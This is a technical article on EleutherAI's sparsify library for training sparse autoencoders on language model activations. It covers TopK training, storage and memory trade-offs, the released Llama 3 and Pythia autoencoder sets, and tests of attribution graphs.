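# EleutherAI's sparsify library (formerly EleutherAI/sae): origin, design and releases

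## Sparse autoencoders and the TopK method the library adopted

Sparsify is an open-source Python library from the research group EleutherAI that trains sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the internal activations of language models. Both are small networks that turn a long vector of uninterpretable numbers into a short list of active features that people can try to interpret.

### Activations, neurons and features

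A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries. The residual stream is the activation vector that passes from one transformer layer to the next, and each layer adds its output to it. When researchers refer to neurons, they usually mean the hidden units of the MLP, the feed-forward block in each layer.

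Early work on image models suggested that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in its activation space. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't interpret the model just by labelling neurons and have to recover the directions another way.

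That was the standard motivation in 2024, when EleutherAI started the library, but by late 2026 it was in dispute. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in one open model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. However, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs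 are not already clean, part 1* and found that the number of neurons a model needs per token grows with its size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. The case for training a second network to interpret the first is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024, but the dispute is not settled.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation of width *d* and computes *n* hidden units, called latents. The ratio of *n* to *d* is called the expansion factor, and *n* is usually many times *d*. The decoder stores one direction in activation space for each latent and reconstructs the activation by summing these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while allowing only a few latents to be nonzero on any one token. A researcher can then collect the passages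 on which a given latent is active and look for what they have in common.

### The ReLU design and its L1 penalty

The older way to keep most latents at zero was to charge for them in the training loss. With *x* for the activation, *z* for the vector of latents and *x̂* for the reconstruction, the design is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

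$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. Training also has to hold the decoder directions at length one. Otherwise the penalty could be brought close to zero by making every latent tiny and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

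The penalty has two faults. First, it depends on how large a latent is as well as whether it is active, so it shrinks every active latent. If a single latent's accurate value would be *a*, minimising (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z* gives *z* = *a* − λ/2, which is too small by λ/2. Second, researchers want to choose the number of active latents per token (written L0), but λ controls this only indirectly. To reach a target L0, they have to train several autoencoders with different values of λ and count the active latents in each.

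### The TopK recipe

In June 2024 a team at OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived an idea that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, the k-sparse autoencoder. The encoder first subtracts the learned offset *b*<sub>pre</sub> from the activation and multiplies the result by its weight matrix, which gives one number per latent. The TopK function then keeps the *k* largest of these numbers and sets all the others to zero:

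$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The decoder is unchanged. TopK removes the penalty and its coefficient λ, and the researcher sets the number of active latents, *k*, directly.

For example, suppose activations have three entries and the autoencoder has six latents. The encoder and decoder use the same six directions, which are the positive and negative directions along each axis. Let *x* = (4, 0.5, 2) and *b*<sub>pre</sub> = (1, 1, 0), so that *x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub> = (3, −0.5, 2). The last two columns show the latent values that minimise the L1 loss for two choices of λ.

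| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | TopK, k = 2 | L1, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | | | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 5 and reconstructs (4, 1, 2), which misses only the small second entry. With λ = 1, the L1 version activates the same two latents, but shrinkage makes its squared error three times as large. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the error but also activates a third latent.

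To test for shrinkage in real autoencoders, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder, fixed which latents were active, and solved for the values of those latents that best reconstructed the activation. In the λ = 1 column of the table, this would raise 2.5 back to 3 and 1.5 back to 2. The values rose on average in the ReLU autoencoders but not in the TopK ones. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK does better.

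### Dead latents and the learning rate

Large autoencoders waste much of their capacity because some latents stop activating on any input during training. TopK gives these latents no obvious way to recover, since a latent outside the top *k* contributes nothing to the reconstruction and its weights therefore get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead once it had gone 10 million tokens without activating, and in their tests up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. The problem also occurs without TopK. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents using a different method, and only 12 million of them were alive.

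One of the two remedies, which takes no extra compute, is to initialize the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each latent begins by detecting the same direction it writes. The two matrices then train separately. The OpenAI team found that this initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

The other remedy is an extra loss term, which the team named AuxK. The main reconstruction leaves an error *e* = *x* − *x̂*. AuxK reconstructs *e* using only the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs on that token, typically 512 of them. The squared error of this second reconstruction is added to the loss with a weight of typically 1/32. This gives dead latents a training signal to reconstruct what the active latents miss, and adds about 10% to the computation. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in the team's largest autoencoder, which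 had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate (the size of each training step) at which training still converged fell as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of latents. Four times as many latents therefore require half the rate. EleutherAI's library follows this rule by default. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the project's own description, the library calculates the number of latents for each hookpoint (the named place in the model whose activations it trains on) from the expansion factor and the width there, then sets the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. The rule does not set the overall level of the rate, which depends on the goal. The OpenAI team found that the best rate for training to convergence was about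 four times smaller than the best rate for a limited compute budget.

### Whether TopK is better than L1 on every count

EleutherAI's developers do not plan to support the L1 penalty in the library because they believe TopK is "a Pareto improvement over the L1 approach", meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small, training the ReLU models with a range of learning rates and penalty coefficients. At 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, and the gap widened as the autoencoders grew. The ReLU models had about as few dead latents as the TopK models, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain the gap. The team also tested two newer designs that avoid shrinkage in other ways. Gated autoencoders decide which latents are active separately from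 how large each one is, and ProLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. TopK had lower reconstruction error than ProLU and roughly tied with Gated.

The TopK autoencoder beat all the others on a more demanding test, in which the researchers replaced the language model's real activation with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Even a good score on this test can make an autoencoder look better than it is. By the common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero, the 16-million-latent autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. The team preferred to say that GPT-4, with the reconstruction in place, performed like a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

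Later comparisons by other groups also find that TopK reconstructs activations more accurately than ReLU. In one set of results, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 3.04 for a ReLU autoencoder with 79 active latents per token and 1.91 for a TopK autoencoder with 80. With only 20 active latents, the TopK error is 3.11, about the same as ReLU's with 79.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, scoring autoencoders on eight measures. Its authors trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B and EleutherAI's own Pythia-160M. ReLU came last on reconstruction, and all the other designs also beat it on four measures of whether latents separate concepts cleanly. One of these concerns absorption, a fault in which a latent for, say, words starting with S fails to activate on a few such words because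 other latents respond to them instead.

However, wide ReLU autoencoders got the best scores on one of the benchmark's tests, 1-sparse probing, which picks the single latent that best tracks a labelled concept such as sentiment and measures how well that latent alone classifies new examples. These autoencoders had more than 200 active latents per token, a denser setting than most researchers use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found another exception in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When the strength of each feature varied widely from one occurrence to the next, the L1 autoencoders recovered the true directions better than any other design in the test, which did not include plain TopK. The L1 autoencoders also had a controller that adjusts λ during training until the number of active latents reaches a chosen target. This largely fixes the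 second fault of the L1 penalty but makes training more complex.

Even the original OpenAI results contain a small exception. Gao and colleagues generated simple pattern-based explanations of what activates each latent. The explanations predicted at least 1.5 times as many of the real activations for TopK as for ReLU, but they were slightly less precise.

The developers' claim is false if read literally, but it is still a good reason for a small library to support TopK and drop L1. The exceptions are narrow, and L1 reconstructs less accurately than TopK at the sparsity levels people mostly use.

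### Exactly k latents on every token

The more serious challenge to TopK comes from methods derived from it. Gao and colleagues noted as a limitation that TopK "forces every token to use exactly k latents", which they thought was probably suboptimal. Because some tokens carry more information than others, Gao and colleagues would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

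Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did this with a small change in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024). BatchTopK pools the latents from a batch of *B* tokens and keeps the *B* × *k* largest, instead of the *k* largest for each token. If the example above had a second token whose only positive encoder outputs were 0.4 and 0.3, TopK with *k* = 2 would keep two latents on each token, for a total squared error of 0.25. BatchTopK would keep the four largest values across both tokens (3, 2, 0.5 and 0.4), giving the first token three latents and the second token one. The total squared error would fall to 0.09, still with four latents active.

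After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the pooling with a fixed threshold so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They average the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches, and set anything below that average to zero. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token, and the tokens with the fewest were mainly the marker that opens a text, which carries almost no information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

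They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better on every measure. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less except at the sparsest setting, *k* = 16.

On SAEBench, with fewer than 100 active latents per token, BatchTopK ranks first on reconstruction and plain TopK second. Between 100 and 500, most designs other than ReLU perform about equally. A high rank on reconstruction was a poor guide to performance on the other measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs less accurately than either BatchTopK or TopK, but it scored best on five of the eight measures. Its loss adds up the errors of several nested reconstructions, the first made from a few latents and each later one from a larger group, up to the full set. This encourages the early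 latents to represent broad, common concepts. The Matryoshka loss replaces the plain squared error that Gao and colleagues used for reconstruction, and it works with either TopK or BatchTopK as the activation function. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where the true features are known, Matryoshka again did best at matching latents to features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly level with each other.

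All the TopK variants require the researcher to choose *k*. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active latents learns the wrong features. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that autoencoders with too few active latents had decoder directions that overlapped more and did worse at probing. With many active latents, JumpReLU did much better at probing than BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a reasonable compromise, since no single value is best on all their measures.

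Researchers have begun to leave plain TopK out of their comparisons. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), for example, tests only ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK.

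## The first version in 2024 and how it trains

EleutherAI created the library's code repository, *sae* (2024), on 24 May 2024, about two weeks before Gao and colleagues published the TopK recipe. The README, the repository's introductory document, soon described the library as roughly following that recipe. The README names no individual authors, although Nora Belrose edited a page on which EleutherAI published autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. By November 2024, the repository had 85 commits (saved changes to the code) and no packaged releases.

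An early README survives in *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*, a copy of the code in AlignmentResearch, the GitHub account of the safety non-profit FAR AI. According to its to-do list, the developers had already finished training on several GPUs and the AuxK loss, two items they had marked as high priority. They had also finished sharding, which divides the autoencoders among GPUs, and an option to skip layers.

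In version 1.3.0, EleutherAI still listed two features as future work. One was caching, or saving activations to disk for later runs. The other was a test, like the one OpenAI ran, of how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predictions. The test would use KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.

From the start, the developers emphasised training an autoencoder for every layer at once, whereas other libraries had the user pick one layer. This goal helps explain most of the library's design.

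### One training step

The 2024 README used Pythia-160M as its example, which has 12 layers and activations of width 768. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a training step on this model works as follows:

1. The library converts the text into tokens with the model's own tokenizer and cuts it into chunks of equal length. A batch of 16 chunks holds 32,768 tokens.
2. The language model processes the batch with its weights frozen, so training the autoencoders never changes the model.
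3. The library collects the activations at each hookpoint during this pass. For one layer they form a table of 32,768 rows and 768 columns, which takes about 50 MB at 16 bits per number. All 12 layers take about 600 MB.
4. Each autoencoder reconstructs the activations from its own hookpoint, and the optimizer adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The autoencoders don't affect one another, because the language model goes on using its real activations.
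5. The library discards the activations and starts on the next batch.

Researchers outside EleutherAI have used this procedure with few changes. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training autoencoders on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the library's default optimizer settings and batches of 16. The researchers chose which layers to use for each model but did no other model-specific tuning.

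Training on activations as they arrive can make a batch less varied than its size suggests, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by shuffling. The language model fills a buffer with activations, the autoencoder draws from it in random order, and the model refills it whenever half of them have been used. EleutherAI's README does not describe such a buffer. Larger batches reduce the problem because they draw on more documents.

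### Hookpoints and the number of latents

The early README described training only on whole layers. By November 2024, users could train on any part of the model by giving its name in PyTorch, the underlying software framework. The residual stream remained the default.

The names can contain wildcards. In GPT-2, for example, `h.*.attn` matches the output of the attention block (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) in every layer, and `h.*.mlp.act` matches the inner activations of every MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so using both patterns produces 24 autoencoders in one run. The patterns `h.[012].attn` and `h.[012].mlp.act` restrict training to the first three layers and produce six. The names depend on the model. In Llama 3, layer 10 is `layers.10`, with no `h`.

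The default number of latents depends on the width at each hookpoint, so it can vary within one run. GPT-2 small's attention outputs have 768 entries and its inner MLP activations have 3,072. With an expansion factor of 32, each attention autoencoder has 24,576 latents and each MLP autoencoder has 98,304. Under the inverse-square-root rule, the MLP autoencoders then train with half the learning rate of the attention ones.

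Users can't override these values for a single hookpoint. If they set the number of latents or the learning rate by hand, the library applies that value to every hookpoint. Setting 24,576 latents in the GPT-2 example would leave the attention autoencoders unchanged but reduce the expansion factor of the MLP ones to 8. The library also uses the same *k* for every hookpoint, so training early layers with fewer active latents than late ones requires separate runs. Comparing several values of *k* on one layer also requires a separate run for each value, and every run recomputes the activations.

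### Storing activations or recomputing them

EleutherAI's developers wrote in the README that computing activations on the fly lets the library scale to very large models and datasets "with zero storage overhead", but makes it slower to try different hyperparameters on the same model and data.

Llama 3 8B shows how much storage is at stake. The figures below are rough calculations from the sizes of the model and the dataset, not measurements. Each activation in the residual stream has 4,096 entries, or 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per entry. EleutherAI trained its second set of Llama 3 autoencoders on a text sample of roughly 8.5 billion tokens. Storing the activations of one layer for the whole sample would take

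$$4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 8.5 \times 10^9 \approx 70 \text{ TB},$$

and storing all 32 layers would take about 2.2 petabytes. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, fit in 34 GB.

Recomputing the activations takes processor time instead. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token, so running 8 billion parameters over 8.5 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents on this model has 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 parameters, or about 1.07 billion. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the autoencoder on the same tokens takes about 5.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Running the language model takes about 2.5 times as many operations as training one autoencoder, but if one pass supplies 16 autoencoders, the language model accounts for about 14% of the total.

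If a researcher wanted to try four values of *k* on one layer, storing activations would save three of the four forward passes, or more than half of all the computation. With 16 layers, it would save only about 10% and need more than a petabyte of disk. Recomputing is therefore the better choice for the many-layer runs EleutherAI had in mind, but a poor one for careful experiments on a single layer.

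These estimates assume a dense autoencoder, in which every latent takes part in every calculation. With TopK, almost all latents are zero, and code that skips the zeros wherever it can needs as little as a sixth of the operations. The language model's share of the computation in a 16-layer run would then rise to about half, so storing activations becomes more worthwhile as the autoencoder code gets faster.

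#### How other libraries handle it

The README says that computing activations on the fly distinguishes the library from "most other SAE libraries", such as SAELens, another open-source training library. That comparison was misleading even in 2024, because SAELens could also compute activations on the fly. Its June 2024 documentation describes a component that generates activations while the autoencoder trains, with an optional path to a disk cache. SAELens' current guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, presents caching, which EleutherAI's library doesn't offer, as a further step for faster experiments and warns that it can take a very large amount of disk space.

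A SAELens training configuration names a single hookpoint, so its standard run can't use the same forward pass to train autoencoders on 16 layers. But SAELens documents seven autoencoder designs with many settings for each, and its developers advise against plain TopK for most purposes. EleutherAI's developers wanted a small library with few options.

Like EleutherAI, He and colleagues generated activations on the fly when they trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B. They reported that this let them train on a model of this size with a single A100 GPU. They estimated that storing activations in advance would have required about 2 TB of disk and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. The 2 TB figure is low for a full training run, because at 8,192 bytes per token it holds only about 250 million tokens. Reading the 70 TB in the example above at 500 MB per second would take about 39 hours.

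The 256 autoencoders also show the drawback of recomputing activations. He et al. trained two widths at each of 128 positions in the model, and acknowledged that this meant generating the same activations more than once.

#### Smaller caches

Later work has made storing activations more practical than it seemed when EleutherAI chose to avoid it. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of MLPs from their inputs and need activations from all layers at once. The library shrinks its activation cache by up to 3.6 times by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the result. The paper reports that caching is much more efficient than recomputing when training uses the same activations several times.

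*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) proposes saving more storage by keeping fewer activations and training on each of them repeatedly. Reconstruction quality rose steeply with the number of distinct activations at first and then levelled off, so a cache 8 to 64 times smaller was enough in the paper's tests. That would shrink the 70 TB for one layer of Llama 3 8B to between 1 and 9 TB, which an ordinary research group can afford. All 32 layers would still need 35 TB or more.

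Compression changes which features the autoencoder learns, but so does a tiny change to the data or a different random seed. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) trained autoencoders on altered copies of a GPT-2 cache and counted how many of the original features reappeared. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits kept 60.6% of them, changing one value in a million by the smallest possible amount kept 70.5%, and starting from a different random seed kept 23.0%. Most of the loss after rounding therefore comes from the instability of training, and the rounding itself adds little.

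Recomputing activations does not avoid the precision problem either. Yeung found that running the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, lost slightly more features than one method of storing activations in 8 bits. The basic example in EleutherAI's README loads the model in bfloat16, and the largest example loads it in 8 bits.

### Training many layers on several GPUs

The README gives two commands for training on Llama 3 8B with several GPUs. The first trains autoencoders on layers 16 and 24 using the default method, Distributed Data Parallel. Each GPU holds a full copy of every autoencoder and processes different text. The GPUs then average their gradients, so all the copies make the same update and stay identical.

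EleutherAI calls this method simple but very memory inefficient. The second command trains 16 autoencoders, one for every even-numbered layer, and adds the option `--distribute_modules`, which assigns the autoencoders for different layers to different GPUs. The option was named `--distribute_layers` in the early README, and the developers had renamed it by the time the library could train on parts of a layer. The early command also set the weight of the AuxK loss to zero, so the largest run in the documentation used no extra method to revive dead latents.

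Training 16 autoencoders requires the second method because of the memory they use. With an expansion factor of 32, each autoencoder has the 1.07 billion parameters calculated above. If all numbers are stored in 32 bits, each parameter takes 4 bytes for its weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 17 GB per autoencoder.

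| Memory on each of 8 GPUs | All 16 autoencoders on every GPU | 2 autoencoders per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 69 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Gradients | 69 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 137 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 8B in 8-bit precision | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Total | 283 GB | 42 GB |

The developers state that the second command needs no more than 48 GB per GPU on a machine with eight GPUs. The estimate in the last column is under that limit, while the one in the first column is far over it. Keeping the optimizer's running averages in 8 bits would reduce the memory needed from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, but 16 autoencoders would still take 172 GB on every GPU. With only two layers, as in the first command, copying everything takes about 34 GB per GPU plus the language model, and a GPU with 80 GB can hold both.

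Three other settings in the second command keep memory down:

- **8-bit loading.** The language model takes about 8 GB instead of the 16 GB it needs at 16 bits. In the table, the extra 8 GB would bring the total to 50 GB, just over the limit.
- **Gradient accumulation.** The library adds up gradients over eight minibatches before it updates the weights. If each of the eight GPUs processes one chunk of 2,048 tokens at a time, an update draws on 131,072 tokens, although no GPU ever runs the language model on more than 2,048 at once.
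- **Microbatches.** The library splits each minibatch in two before passing it to the encoder, which computes a number for every latent on every token. If an autoencoder receives the chunks from all eight GPUs together, that is 16,384 × 131,072 numbers, or 8.6 GB at 32 bits. The table leaves only about 6 GB free. Splitting the minibatch halves the requirement to 4.3 GB.

Gradient accumulation and microbatches save memory but slow training, and the right balance depends on the model. *Group-SAE* (2024), which used the library on three Pythia models, reports batch sizes of 131,072 for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-1B, chosen to make full use of the hardware.

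The second method requires the number of GPUs to divide the number of layers evenly. Sixteen layers work on eight GPUs, with two autoencoders on each, but not on six. Training all 32 layers on eight GPUs would put four autoencoders on each and need about 77 GB per GPU by the same estimate, so it would require either larger GPUs or two separate runs, which would repeat the forward passes.

Each autoencoder also has to fit on one GPU. On a 48 GB GPU, with 8 GB taken up by the language model, an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B can have at most about 300,000 latents at 16 bytes per parameter, before counting activations. He et al. avoided this limit by splitting each autoencoder across the GPUs, while every GPU kept its own copy of the language model and its own buffer. Their arrangement suits one very wide autoencoder, while EleutherAI's suits many autoencoders of moderate width, one for each layer.

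## The sparse autoencoders released for Llama 3 and Pythia

In the second half of 2024, EleutherAI published several sets of autoencoders that it had trained with the library. Each set is a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, with one folder for each hookpoint. Researchers can download a set and use it to study the language model without paying to train the autoencoders.

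For Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI released *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, which covers the residual stream at every layer, and *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, a partly finished successor that uses newer text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it released *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* and *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, which cover only two layers. The main Pythia sets are *sae-pythia-70m-32k*, *sae-pythia-160m-32k* and *sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k*. The last is for a version of Pythia-70M trained on the same text with duplicate documents removed.

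| Set | Hookpoints | Latents | Expansion factor | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3-8b-32x | Residual stream, every layer | 131,072 | 32 | RedPajama 1T sample |
| llama-3-8b-32x-v2 | Residual stream: embedding output, odd layers 1 to 29, layer 24 | 131,072 | 32 | RedPajama v2, 8.5 billion tokens (layer 24 only) |
| llama-3.1-8b-32x | MLP outputs, layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | 32 | RedPajama v2, 8.5 billion tokens |
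| llama-3.1-8b-64x | Residual stream and MLP outputs, layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | 64 | RedPajama v2, 8.5 billion tokens |
| pythia-70m-32k | Every layer | 32,768 | 64 | The Pile, 8.2 billion tokens |
| pythia-70m-deduped-32k | Every layer | 32,768 | 64 | Not stated |
| pythia-160m-32k | Every layer | 32,768 | 43 | The Pile, 8.2 billion tokens |

EleutherAI's 32x set for Llama 3.1 has 128 active latents per token, compared with 16 in both Pythia-70M sets and 32 in the Pythia-160M set. EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection page also lists sets for Pythia-410M and the deduplicated Pythia-160M, both from August 2024. Sets for Llama 3.2 1B and a small DeepSeek model followed in January 2025, along with the first skip transcoders.

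### Unfinished and mislabelled sets

According to the model card, only the layer 24 autoencoder in the v2 set finished training, on all 8.5 billion tokens. The card describes the rest as early checkpoints from a run still in progress, last uploaded at 7,000 steps. If the run used the batch size in the README's eight-GPU command, 131,072 tokens, those steps covered about 0.9 billion tokens, or 11% of the sample. EleutherAI last changed the repository on 16 July 2024, four days after creating it, and the files were still the same ten months later.

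On 9 July 2024, EleutherAI corrected an off-by-one error in the layer names of its first set of Llama 3 sparse autoencoders, so anyone with an older copy should download it again.

The Pythia autoencoders were probably trained on the residual stream, although their model cards describe them as autoencoders for MLP outputs. Their folders have names such as `layers.10`, the library's name for a whole layer, whereas an MLP folder would be `layers.10.mlp`. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, treated them as residual-stream autoencoders and found that they reconstruct the residual stream accurately, which autoencoders for MLP outputs would be unlikely to do.

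### Loading an autoencoder and reading its latents

The code below loads the only finished autoencoder in the v2 set and computes its latents for a short sentence. It uses the library's 2024 package name, `sae`.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from sae import Sae

name = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B"
repo = "EleutherAI/sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
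model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
autoencoder = Sae.load_from_hub(repo, hookpoint="layers.24")

text = tokenizer("The cat sat down.", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.inference_mode():
    hidden = model(**text, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    latents = autoencoder.encode(hidden[25])
```

The result holds the values and indices of the active latents for each token. The code reads the output of layer 24 from entry 25 of `hidden` because entry 0 is the embedding output, the vector for each token before the first layer.

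The library can also load a whole set with `load_many`, which sorts the autoencoders by layer. The example in EleutherAI's README then pairs them in order with the model's hidden states. This works when the set covers the embedding output and every layer, but not with the v2 set, which skips most even layers. With v2, the example would pass the output of layer 1 to the autoencoder for layer 3. The outputs of both layers have 4,096 entries, so the code would run without an error but produce meaningless latents.

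### MultiTopK and the 64x set

A researcher may want few active latents when reading them by hand and many when accuracy matters more. An ordinary TopK autoencoder adapts badly to changes in this number. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active latents improves its reconstructions only up to about the *k* used in training.

This is because training ignores every latent below the cutoff. In the earlier example with *k* = 2, the autoencoder kept the values 3 and 2 and had a squared error of 0.25. Suppose it also had a seventh latent with the same decoder direction as the first, (1, 0, 0), and an encoder output of 1.5 on this token. That latent has no effect with *k* = 2, but with *k* = 3 it adds 1.5 to an entry that was already correct, and the squared error rises to 2.5.

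MultiTopK, another idea from the OpenAI paper, trains the autoencoder at more than one sparsity level at once. Gao and colleagues used the loss

$$\text{loss} = L(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}L(4k),$$

where *L*(*k*) is the squared reconstruction error with *k* active latents. The second term penalises the seventh latent in the example, so training reduces its output on that token or turns its direction towards something the other latents miss. The OpenAI team found that two terms were enough for the reconstruction to keep improving as latents were added, including at values of *k* that the loss did not contain. The autoencoder was slightly less accurate at the original *k*.

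EleutherAI used this loss for the 64x set, so users can choose the sparsity level when they run those autoencoders.

### Reconstruction accuracy and tracing effects between layers

Li tested five pairs of EleutherAI's Pythia autoencoders, each pair covering two neighbouring layers, on 512 token positions from held-out text. Li measured accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. The FVU was 0.125 and 0.148 at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and 0.071 and 0.063 at layers 6 and 7 of Pythia-160M. A public ReLU set for the deduplicated Pythia-70M did worse than EleutherAI's TopK set at the same layers, but it was trained on only 2 billion tokens.

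Li also trained new autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M on 200 million activations. They had half as many latents as EleutherAI's and twice as many active ones, and their FVU was about 0.109 at layer 3 and 0.155 at layer 4. The extra active latents make the comparison uneven, but the results suggest that a user can match the released Pythia-70M autoencoders on reconstruction with a small fraction of the training data.

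Li's paper is mainly about what happens when researchers use these autoencoders to trace effects through the model. They set one latent to zero at one layer and check which latents change at the next. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer for one latent at a time. An attribution graph uses derivatives to estimate the answer for all latents, but it assumes that the same latents stay active at the next layer.

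With TopK, that assumption usually fails. Suppose *k* = 2 and three latents have encoder outputs of 3, 1.02 and 1. If the intervention lowers the second output by 0.03, the third latent replaces the second in the top two. The second latent's activation drops from 1.02 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 1, although no encoder output changed by more than 0.03.

Li found that zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values. The standard attribution graph predicted no change for the latents that switched on. Reducing a latent by only 10% changed which ones were active in 19% to 25% of cases.

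Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the encoder outputs and then applies TopK again. The last two columns of the table show each graph's median error when one latent is set to zero. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Autoencoders | Layers | FVU | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1, 2 | 0.110, 0.165 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
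| Pythia-70M | 3, 4 | 0.125, 0.148 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M | 4, 5 | 0.148, 0.103 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-70M deduplicated | 3, 4 | 0.126, 0.164 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-160M | 6, 7 | 0.071, 0.063 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| ReLU set, Pythia-70M deduplicated | 3, 4 | 0.174, 0.217 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

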